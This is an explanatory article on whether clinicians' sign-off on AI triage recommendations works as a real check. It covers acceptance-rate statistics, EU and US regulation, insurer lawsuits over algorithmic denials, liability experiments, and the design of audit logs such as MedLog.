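Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right recommendations that clinicians accept, and b is the share of wrong ones that they accept. Sign-off works as a check only if b is low. Departments with very different values of p, a and b can report the same acceptance rate, so that rate alone doesn't show whether b is low. In this invented example, each department receives 1,000 recommendations.

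| | Good tool, careful nurses | Weaker tool, inattentive nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations | 950 | 800 |
| Right ones accepted | 940 | 760 |
| Wrong ones accepted | 10 | 190 |
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |

The careful nurses stop 40 of their tool's 50 errors, while the inattentive nurses accept 95% of their tool's recommendations, right or wrong, and stop 10 of its 200 errors. Both departments would report the same reassuring 95% acceptance rate to the hospital's board.

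Commercial tools differ enough for this to matter in practice. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) tested three products for detecting brain bleeds on 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. The products' flags were correct 51%, 54% and 80% of the time. If a radiologist accepted 80 of every 100 flags, all 80 could be correct with the best product, but at least 29 would be false alarms with the worst. The acceptance rate also excludes bleeds that the software failed to flag, and the worst product missed 68 of 176.

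High agreement may not mean that the tool influenced decisions. The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests for which they saw an alert, which alone would look like strong acceptance of correct advice. But dispatchers in the same trial who never saw the alert agreed with it 90.5% of the time. An ordinary log has no such comparison, so anyone relying on it would credit the tool with decisions that the dispatchers were going to make anyway.

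The few overrides can be more informative than the acceptances. In the Canadian data, which Physician's Weekly summarises, software computed a triage level for 229,744 patients and nurses changed 19,566 of them, mostly to a more urgent level. Patients whom the nurses left at levels 4 and 5 had fewer hospital admissions, intensive care consultations and deaths than the patients whom the software alone would have put there, so the nurses had evidently picked out some of the sicker ones. Part of the difference in admissions and consultations may arise because doctors give more attention to patients with a more urgent level. Still, the nurses accepted more than nine in ten recommendations and appear to have made triage safer by changing the others.

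Nurses won't improve every kind of prediction. In a 2025 study by Nover and colleagues, summarised by epocrates, nurses predicted at triage whether each patient would need admission. They were right 81.6% of the time and a model 85.4%, and combining the two did no better than the model alone. Accepting nearly all forecasts of this kind, which are used to plan beds, would do little harm. An acuity level is different because the nurse may have noticed something about the patient that was never entered into the software.

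## What the law requires and who is held responsible

The law on triage AI often requires a person with the power to override the software, and sometimes a record, but rarely any evidence that this person catches errors. A hospital whose nurses accept 95% of a tool's recommendations, right or wrong, could therefore comply with most of the law. If a patient is harmed, however, a court may closely examine the decision of the person who could have overridden the tool.

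### Which triage tools the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. Point 5(d) of Annex III lists systems that classify emergency calls or set priorities for sending ambulances, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" (European Union, 2024).

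The European Commission reads this broadly. Its page of official examples, *Essential Services*, includes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of a life-threatening condition, even if the call-taker makes the decision. The Copenhagen cardiac arrest model closely fits that description. The list does not cover software that only transcribes a call and picks out keywords.

The page also includes tools that prioritise patients in emergency departments "without performing clinical assessment", but a tool that predicts intensive care admission from vital signs arguably does assess the patient. It would then probably count as a medical device and could still be high-risk by the other route. Online forms that sort routine requests in general practice fit point 5(d) less clearly, because most of those patients aren't seeking emergency care. The Commission published a draft of fuller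 guidelines on 19 May 2026, with no timetable for adoption. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that even the final version will not be binding.

### Logs, information and oversight

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current wording of the main duties on companies that supply these systems.

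Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and check how it is operating. For remote biometric identification, the article lists what to record, including who verified a match. Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm that match before anyone acts on it. Article 12 has no such list for triage, so a triage log could apparently comply without showing who accepted a recommendation or which reasons the screen displayed.

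Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups of patients. They must also describe any ability the system has to explain its output, but only "where applicable". The article therefore gives more support to Theunissen and Browning, who wanted explanations of the whole system, than to a demand for reasons with every recommendation.

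Article 14, on human oversight, requires the supplier to provide the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override that output. It must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

Making clinicians aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since planted errors lowered the scores even of the specially trained doctors in Pakistan. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that this part of the Act focuses on the supplier, although workplace design also causes the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but conditions such as the length of the queue are under the hospital's control. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of awareness of it, and suggest that technical standards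 should draw on research into how people use AI.

The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) sets out the hospital's own duties. As a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. A nurse who fears blame for overriding the tool arguably lacks that authority. The article doesn't mention time, but a nurse with only a few seconds per recommendation arguably lacks support. The hospital must also monitor the system, tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short, because a patient may bring a negligence claim years after the visit.

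### What the Digital Omnibus changed

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties would have started for Annex III systems.

| Systems | Original date | Current date |
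|---|---|---|
| High-risk through Annex III, including emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as, or as part of, a regulated product, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

An acuity tool that is both a medical device and an emergency triage system could fall under either row. The amended Act requires the tool's supplier to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but this doesn't clearly settle which date applies, so a cautious hospital would plan for 2027.

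The Act will apply to a system first sold before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed, which should cover many public hospitals. A private hospital could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely without complying. This exemption gives suppliers a reason not to update an old model, even when the patients it assesses have changed and it needs retraining.

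The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 14, 26 and 86, but it weakened a related duty that already applies. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and states that they do not have to guarantee any particular level for any individual. Until December 2027, this weaker duty is the Act's only requirement on training triage nurses.

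The duties could shrink further for medical devices. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply. Those articles cover logs and human oversight, but not the hospital's duties, which are in Article 26. A separate proposal of December 2025 would move medical devices to the part of the Act's list of product laws where most of the Act does not apply directly. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* summarises the proposal.

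### The patient's right to an explanation

The European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and, in the person's view, harms their health, safety or rights. A patient who waited two hours at triage level 3 and then collapsed would have a good case that the decision to assign her that level qualified.

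A patient who asked for an explanation would be asking what part the software played in the decision, which a SHAP chart doesn't show. To answer her, the hospital would need to know what the tool recommended, what the nurse decided and whether the recommendation influenced the decision. The right to this explanation doesn't apply if the tool is high-risk only as a medical device.

It is doubtful whether patients can use Article 86 now. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Chapter III, so they are postponed, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act. On a plain reading, a hospital with an existing, unchanged tool can probably refuse a request under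 Article 86.

EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the restriction can still apply when a human signs off. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was an automated decision when lenders relied on it heavily in deciding whether to grant a contract. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it held that the person affected can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied. Both cases concern credit, but if a court extended the reasoning to triage, the tool's output might count as an automated decision in a department whose nurses almost always accepted it.

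### The American test of independent review

American law asks something closer to the question in this field: can the clinician check the basis of the recommendation? It uses the answer to decide whether software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support escapes regulation as a device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets for manufacturers:

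- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA, which regulates medical devices, issued this non-binding guidance on 6 January 2026 and a corrected version on 29 January. For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends a plain-language account of the algorithm, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs. These recommendations apply however complex or proprietary the model is.

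An opaque model therefore doesn't fail automatically. In one FDA example of failure, a tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram, the doctor has plenty of time to consider the suggestion, and the tool's maker discloses that it trained the algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten sites. The tool is still a device because the doctor can't tell which information the tool took from the record, whether the validation data were independent or which variables mattered most for the patient.

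The FDA doesn't accept that software for urgent decisions, such as emergency triage, can meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis". It adds that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. On this reading, sepsis and stroke alerts are devices, and so is an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a specialist centre. Earlier guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the move to the fourth leaves the overall approach unchanged, and notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical".

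The tool that put the breathless woman at level 2 used vital signs that the nurse had taken once. The FDA generally doesn't treat single readings as a pattern, so the tool might pass the first criterion. It would probably fail the fourth, because the nurse has to assign a level within minutes. Its maker would then need to treat it as a device, even if it gave a more detailed rationale.

This is a realistic view of what a nurse can review, and it agrees with Janhonen and colleagues' argument about time. A tool that fails the test comes under FDA oversight rather than being banned, and the agency can require evidence of its safety and performance. The statute does not then require that the nurse be able to review each recommendation. The tools that leave the least time for checking therefore depend most on the FDA's review beforehand, but the hospital may still present the nurse's signature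 as the safeguard.

### Transparency rules for health records

Federal rules also cover the electronic record systems through which many hospitals receive predictive tools. In a rule known as HTI-1, the federal health IT office required developers of certified systems to make 31 "source attributes" available for each predictive tool they supply, starting in January 2025. These include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, training data, external validation, performance measures and update schedule. People often call this information a model card.

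A model card would give a triage lead much of what she needs before the tool goes live, though it describes the model and not the recommendation for one patient. The rule also has a large gap when another company makes the tool and the record developer doesn't supply it as part of its own product, because the developer then has to provide a place for the information but doesn't have to obtain it.

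In December 2025 the same office proposed removing the model-card requirements as part of HTI-5, a deregulatory package that would also cut more than half of its certification criteria. A hospital can protect itself by writing the same requirements into its contract with the vendor, where they would still apply even if the federal rule were changed or removed.

### Clinical safety standards in England

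England regulates the hospital's side more directly. Two NHS standards, issued under the Health and Social Care Act 2012, apply to health software whether or not it uses AI. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that uses the software. Both the manufacturer and that organisation must appoint a suitably trained registered clinician as clinical safety officer. They must also keep a hazard log and a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risks are acceptable.

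An obvious hazard for an acuity tool would be wrongly recommending a less urgent level, and many hospitals would be tempted to list nurse review as the control. The experiments with planted errors give a safety officer good grounds to ask for evidence that this control works. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment may also need to meet the UK's medical device regulations. The device regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. The General Medical Council says doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take when using AI.

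### Two insurers and the doctor's signature

The best-documented disputes about nominal approval concern American health insurers. They involve payment for care, not triage, but they show how a professional's signature can become a formality when an organisation processes decisions in bulk.

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system the insurer Cigna used to check whether the test or procedure on a claim was on its list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that submitting 50 denials took ten seconds and didn't involve opening the patients' files.

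Cigna replied that the reporting was biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple sorting software that involved no AI and sped up payment for routine procedures. It also pointed out that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care, although some patients received a bill.

Patients sued Cigna in California. In March 2025, federal judge Dale Drozd dismissed parts of the case but let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue. The patients' health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was medically necessary. Drozd held that, on the facts alleged, Cigna couldn't reasonably interpret that requirement as letting an algorithm make the decision. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

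The second case concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In a suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families alleged that UnitedHealth used these estimates to override doctors and end payment early. They put the tool's error rate at 90% because insurers or judges had reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

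At these rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong is probably well below 90%, but with so few appeals, the company could make many mistakes without discovering them. The same information is missing for the warnings that the German radiologists rejected.

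STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind nH Predict set targets for keeping patients' stays within 3% of the tool's predictions in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. UnitedHealth answered that the tool served as a guide to the care a patient might need and didn't make coverage decisions, which were based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. He let two contract claims proceed. The insurer's documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, and judging whether it had kept that promise did not require him to rule on Medicare benefits. This decision also left the allegations unproved.

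An insurer saves money by denying a claim, whereas a triage nurse gains nothing personally from assigning the wrong level. Patients also have time to appeal a bill, but not their place in the queue. Two risks still apply to both settings. Bulk approval is possible wherever software lets a person clear several recommendations at once, as the German list of normal-tagged scans did. A target for agreement with the tool would also undermine sign-off in an emergency department as much as in an insurance office, because nurses would have to stop overriding the tool to meet it. A manager might be tempted to set such a target because the high-agreement nurses in the TriageGO study did well.

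### State laws that require a clinician's decision

Several states responded by requiring a person to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary.

| State law | In force from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 | 2025 | Only a physician or other competent licensed professional may make the decision |
| Texas, SB 815 | 2025 | Reviewers may not use an automated system to make an adverse decision, wholly or partly |
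| Maryland, HB 820 | 2025 | AI may not deny, delay or change care |
| Nebraska, LB 77 | 2026 | AI may not be the sole basis for refusing care |
| Arizona, HB 2175 | 2026 | A medical director must review each denial personally and use independent judgement |

Nebraska's wording is the easiest to satisfy with a nominal check, since an insurer can argue that once a doctor clicks to approve, the AI's output is no longer the sole basis for the decision. Arizona's requires the most of the doctor, but it doesn't set a minimum review time or require insurers to measure how often reviewers disagree with the software, so a regulator would still have to prove that a fast review wasn't independent. California usefully requires that the tool be open to inspection and that insurers periodically review its performance.

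These laws regulate insurers, so they don't apply to triage. A separate Texas law, SB 1188, is more relevant. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell the patient about its use. Like the insurance laws, it requires a review but doesn't test the quality of that review.

### How sign-off can move the blame

In negligence cases, courts usually consider whether a professional acted as a competent colleague would have. A signed record makes it easy to apply that test to the nurse because it contains her name and the triage level she accepted. It probably omits the number of people waiting, the interruption halfway through and the fact that the tool never received the medication list. Managers and vendors made the decisions that left her unable to check properly, but those decisions are less well documented.

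*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) uses an imaginary clinic to show how doctors can be blamed for errors in a workflow that their clinic designed. The clinic buys an accurate system for a task such as detecting sepsis, tells its doctors to review the output instead of making full assessments, and gives them more patients because reviewing is quicker. The doctors soon accept nearly everything, and they bear the blame if the system errs. The paper borrows the term "liability sponge" for a person in that position. It proposes training and enough time for review, and cautions that explanations may not help because doctors can't always use them well.

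This argument concerns a hypothetical clinic, and courts can divide liability among several parties. In the United States, though, Mello and Guha warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2024 that vendors' contracts may shift responsibility to the hospital through disclaimers and limits on liability. They advised hospitals to negotiate those terms, but nurses normally have no part in that negotiation.

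A new EU Product Liability Directive will make claims against manufacturers easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence. The Commission has dropped a companion proposal on fault-based liability for AI, so claims against clinicians and hospitals remain under national law.

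### What mock jurors decide

Few real verdicts involve clinicians and AI, so researchers have put invented cases to members of the public. In a randomised study in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

| What participants read about the AI | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
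|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and they learned how often its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right made the radiologist look worse. Agreeing with an AI that was wrong gave little protection compared with using no AI, and those differences could be due to chance. Still, a clinician deciding whether to agree with the AI has a clear incentive to do so, which may explain the extra errors in the kept-record experiment.

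Information about false alarms removed the effect in the brain-bleed case. In the lung-cancer case it made a smaller difference that could be due to chance. A triage tool's positive predictive value is therefore also useful in court. A jury that learns only that the tool recommended level 2 may wonder how any nurse could ignore it. If the jury also learns that six of every seven such flags are false, as in the earlier example, the nurse's decision looks more ordinary.

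A further experiment from the same group, published in 2026, varied how the radiologist worked. In one version he read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and in the other he read it first without the AI and then again with it. In both versions, the AI flagged the brain bleed and he missed it. About three-quarters of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with just over half when he had read it twice.

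The second reading therefore protected the radiologist, even though the patient's outcome was identical. The evidence that the same procedure protects patients is weaker, since neither trial comparing the two orders showed that judging first catches more errors. So a hospital could adopt a two-step procedure on its lawyers' advice and gain a better defence without catching more mistakes. The procedure would also take time that a triage nurse hardly has.

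An earlier experiment shows that blame also depends on what the AI advised. In 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave about 2,000 American adults cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a drug dose. Participants put the least blame on doctors who accepted advice to give standard care. Rejecting advice to depart from standard care didn't protect doctors in the same way.

All three experiments used short written accounts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with each other, any of which could change the percentages. None of the accounts involved a triage nurse, whom jurors might treat more leniently because she has only minutes to decide and no scan to re-examine.

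### What professional bodies ask of clinicians

American professional bodies disagree about how much of this responsibility clinicians should bear. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license doctors, said that a physician who chooses to use AI is responsible for responding properly to its recommendations. It expects doctors to have a rationale when they follow the AI and to document one when they depart from it. The expectation of a rationale for following the AI is important because many sign-off screens prompt for a reason only after an override.

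The American Medical Association wants liability to fall on the party best placed to know about a danger and prevent it. If an organisation makes staff use an AI tool and thereby prevents them from reducing its risks, the association wants the organisation to be liable. This fits emergency triage better than the boards' position does, since a nurse can't normally choose to work without the department's software.

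The *Proposed Policy Positions* of AMIA, the American health informatics association, go furthest in rejecting a clinician's signature as a sufficient safeguard. They state that "'Clinician checks output' is not enough" because the clinician has so little information when checking. The draft would require oversight of a tool's design, approval, use with patients and later monitoring, with someone accountable for each. It would also require explanations and documentation, reviewed by people and not only by a second AI. These proposals create no legal duties, but a hospital that adopted them would have to name both the person who chose the threshold for level 2 and the nurse who accepted the result.

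## What an explanation log should contain

An explanation log has at least three users: the nurse making the triage decision, the clinician who sees the patient next, and the investigator who examines the case if the patient comes to harm. They need different information, so a hospital should store far more than it displays.

The nurse needs only the few facts that could change her mind within seconds. The next clinician, usually a doctor, may open the record an hour later and find just "level 3". The nurse and the tool may have agreed on that level, or the nurse may have overridden a recommendation of level 2, which would be a good reason to see the patient sooner. If the record says "level 2", the doctor may take it for the nurse's own worry when she had only accepted the tool's advice. A short note would prevent this confusion, and writers on surgery already ask for one. *Artificial Intelligence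 and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the output the clinician reviewed, its main limitations and the clinician's interpretation. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from British bowel surgeons, says the role and extent of AI involvement should be stated.

The investigator has days rather than seconds and needs to reconstruct what happened. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the conferences where hospital staff review deaths and complications so that they can review failures of clinical AI. Its list of evidence to preserve includes the input, the output, the user's role, the model version and the state of the interface. It treats an unknown model version, or an output that nobody can reproduce, as a possible fault in the hospital's governance that needs correcting. For language models, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025)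 adds runtime settings such as the random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the output varies between runs.

If nobody reports a failure when it happens, the log the software saved automatically will sometimes be the only evidence an investigator has. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body found signs in 2026 that the routes for reporting AI-related incidents were still immature, according to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026).

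### MedLog, field by field

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common format for such records. The format is called MedLog, after syslog, which computer systems have long used to record events. Each run of a model creates one record with nine fields.

| Field | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Header | Time of the run, the server, an identifier for the event and the MedLog version |
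| Model | The model and its exact version, with links to documents about it and its training data |
| User | The person or program that called the model |
| Target | The patient, or another subject such as an insurance claim |
| Inputs | The data or prompt that the model received, or a pointer to them |
| Artifacts | By-products such as SHAP values, reasoning text, retrieved documents and uncertainty estimates |
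| Outputs | Scores, recommendations and rationales meant for the user |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did next and how the patient fared, where known |
| Feedback | Users' ratings and comments |

Storing the full list of SHAP values under artifacts and the sentence written for the nurse under outputs lets an investigator see what the sentence left out. MedLog doesn't specifically list the cutoff that converts a predicted risk into a triage level. When the hospital sets that cutoff itself, the model version doesn't identify it, so a triage log should store it separately.

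The software builds each record from a series of messages. It sends the first, containing the header, model, user, target and inputs, as the model starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. Later messages add the other fields under the same identifier, and staff can attach an outcome weeks afterwards. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical description from the Harvard group behind the protocol, makes the logging channels write-once. This makes it harder to alter an entry after a bad outcome, though somebody with direct access to the database might still be able to. The specification also has a separate message for content shown to a person. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog* (2026) dates the revised release, with its four pilots, to 28 June 2026.

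### What four pilots found

| Site | What the model does | Days | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicts organ failure in intensive care | 114 | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Predicts worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | 289 | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Answers questions for reports on sepsis care | 89 | 60 | 3,766 |
| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 244 | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

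None of these models does triage, but the Bern one is close, since it raises an alarm when a patient seems about to deteriorate. It recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes. Doctors had complained of frequent alarms just after admission, and the log showed that 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour. The average patient had about 88 hours of records, at one every five minutes, so the first hour was roughly 1% of the monitoring time. Patients who later went into organ failure had about the same first-hour alarm rate as those who stayed stable, so these alarms did little to distinguish the two groups, and the hospital stopped sending them.

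Nobody at the bedside could have noticed the second finding. Among records from patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last blood test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. Doctors order tests for patients who worry them, and the model had apparently learned to treat the lack of a recent test as a sign of lower risk. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) analyses the general mechanism, in which test orders, consultations and changes in monitoring can carry a clinician's existing concern into a model. The exact figures are uncertain because the records came from only 72 patients, and probably few of them went 22 hours without a test. But it is still alarming that the score fell as the last test got older, because a doctor would read a falling score as improvement.

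The model's developers had looked for this effect before and found it minor, but their test had excluded the moments when key measurements were missing, which is when the problem occurs. An emergency department could have the same problem if its tool kept recalculating the risk of people in the waiting room from vital signs taken on arrival. A rationale that lists the main contributors wouldn't reveal it, but the Bern log did because the researchers had stored the age of every laboratory result.

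The log in Ho Chi Minh City made it possible to check rejected alerts, which was not yet possible in the German breast screening study. For one patient, Noori and colleagues found five alerts that a clinician had dismissed or doubted but that came within six hours before the tetanus reached its most severe grade. They counted 20 others as false alarms. The clinician who judged the alerts wasn't treating the patient, so the alerts probably didn't change the course of the illness. But the system created a record only when the predicted risk passed 50%, so the log contains none of the deteriorations that the model missed. A triage log needs an entry for every patient, including those the model doesn't flag.

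The San Diego model answered each question seven times. Pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% on whether the patient had an infection. An investigator who reruns a language model may therefore get a different answer from the one the nurse saw, so the hospital has to save the original output.

The New York log showed that the model underestimated missed appointments in one small group. For evening appointments, which made up 0.07% of the total, the model predicted that 31.7% of patients would miss their appointment, but 58.5% did. An average over nearly three million records would have hidden this error.

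### What to keep, and for how long

MedLog lets a hospital keep a compact record of every run and add detailed traces for a random sample, when the risk is high, or for a while after a major update. The traces can expire sooner than the compact records. Noori and colleagues warn that saving only high-risk cases biases the log towards those already recognised as unusual. Saving only those cases would be a serious mistake in triage, because an under-triaged patient is by definition one who looked less urgent at the time. At 10 kilobytes each, compact records for 80,000 visits a year would take up less than a gigabyte.

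MedLog can save space and protect privacy by storing pointers to the data instead of copies, as the Bern pilot did. This is sensible for a brain scan but risky for vital signs. If a nurse later corrects an oxygen reading from 94% to 91%, a pointer may lead the investigator to 91%, a value the model never received. A triage tool uses perhaps a dozen values, so the log can copy them.

The hospital can delete the full list of SHAP values after some months, since anyone with the inputs, the model and the reference patients can recalculate it. It has to keep the model itself, so if a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the hospital needs a contract that obliges the vendor to keep old versions for as long as a patient could bring a claim.

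### What sign-off needs as well

MedLog's core fields describe the model's run in detail but cover the clinician's part only loosely, under outcomes and feedback. A sign-off record needs six more items.

The most valuable entry in an explanation log is the clinician's judgement before she sees the AI's advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. With the AI, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Neither number could be calculated from a log of final answers alone. In 33 of the 46 cases, the clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI had agreed with. Without the first diagnosis on record, these cases would look like ordinary overrides of the AI.

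The log also needs a timestamped copy of exactly what the screen displayed. *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026) could not establish which parts of the AI's advice physicians had viewed, adopted or rejected, because the researchers had only the final written plans. The copy should show whether an output was at the top of the nurse's screen or she had to scroll down to see it.

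The log should have a separate field for missing and stale inputs. An empty medication list can mean that the patient takes no medication or that the list never arrived, and the model may treat the two alike.

Software can record the time from display to decision without any effort from the nurse, but the number is easy to misread. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) used screen recordings and interaction logs to time doctors, and found that junior clinicians seemed to finish cases about 32% faster with the AI, although the average time for all clinicians barely changed. Junior clinicians also interacted with the software less than senior clinicians did. A fast decision may be careless or merely easy, and a slow one may only mean that the nurse was called away, so times are nearly useless for judging a single decision but informative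 across hundreds.

The log needs more options for the action taken than "accept" and "override". *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a design for training models on clinicians' overrides, uses accept, modify and reject, and also records what the clinician did instead. Keeping a patient at level 3 but rechecking her early would count as modifying the advice. The paper also argues that a hospital must record this information from the first patient, since nobody can reconstruct it later.

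Finally, the log should include the nurse's reason for following or rejecting the recommendation whenever it differs from her first judgement. Both choices then take one tap, so agreeing is no longer quicker. We do not know whether this makes nurses more willing to disagree.

### A sample entry

The following entry is for the invented 67-year-old woman with breathlessness, whom the nurse kept at level 3 although the tool recommended level 2. The right-hand column marks what the nurse sees at the desk and what the doctor sees later, while the investigator can see the whole entry.

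| Field | Entry | Shown to |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Event 20417, run at 14:03:31 | – |
| Model | Acuity model 4.2.1, fitted to this hospital | – |
| Limit for level 2 | 6% risk of critical care, set by the triage committee in January | Nurse |
| User | Triage nurse, staff code 118 | – |
| Target | Patient code 88213 | – |
| Inputs | Age 67, female, walked in, breathlessness, heart failure; pulse 104, breathing rate 22, oxygen saturation 94%, all measured at 14:01 | Nurse (vital signs) |
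| Missing or stale | Medication list not received; problem list last updated 11 months ago | Nurse (missing list) |
| First judgement | Level 3, entered at 14:03:28 and withheld from the model | Nurse |
| Artifacts | SHAP values for all inputs, with the method and its version | – |
| Outputs | Critical care 9% (range 5% to 14%), surgery 1%, admission 62%; level 2 | Nurse (critical care and level), doctor |
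| Display | Exact copy of the screen, shown at 14:03:32 | – |
| Decision | Level 3 at 14:03:43, 11 seconds after display | Doctor |
| Reason | Readings have another explanation: walk from the car park | Doctor |
| Further action | Repeat vital signs at 14:20 | Nurse, doctor |
| Setting | 23 patients waiting, one triage nurse | – |
| Outcome | Added later | – |
| Feedback | None | – |

The nurse's screen would contain only this:

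> **Level 2 recommended (yours: 3).** Critical care risk: 9 in 100 (range 5–14); level 2 starts at 6. Raised by: breathing rate, heart failure. Used: pulse 104, breathing 22, oxygen 94%. **Not received: medication list.**

That is about 35 words and numbers, which most people can read in ten seconds. The disagreement comes first because it determines how carefully she needs to read the rest. The missing medication list is included because she can ask the patient about it. The doctor's version could be shorter: the tool recommended level 2, the nurse attributed the fast breathing to the walk, and repeat vital signs were due at 14:20.

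### If the patient deteriorates

Suppose the woman collapses in the waiting room at 16:05 and goes to intensive care. A minimal log would contain a nurse's name, a time and the word "overridden", and the inquiry might well end there.

With the full entry, the investigator can start with the inputs. The vital signs match the chart, but the woman's own list of medicines includes a beta-blocker, so her pulse of 104 is more worrying than it looks. The model had no access to that list, and the nurse had a warning that it was missing.

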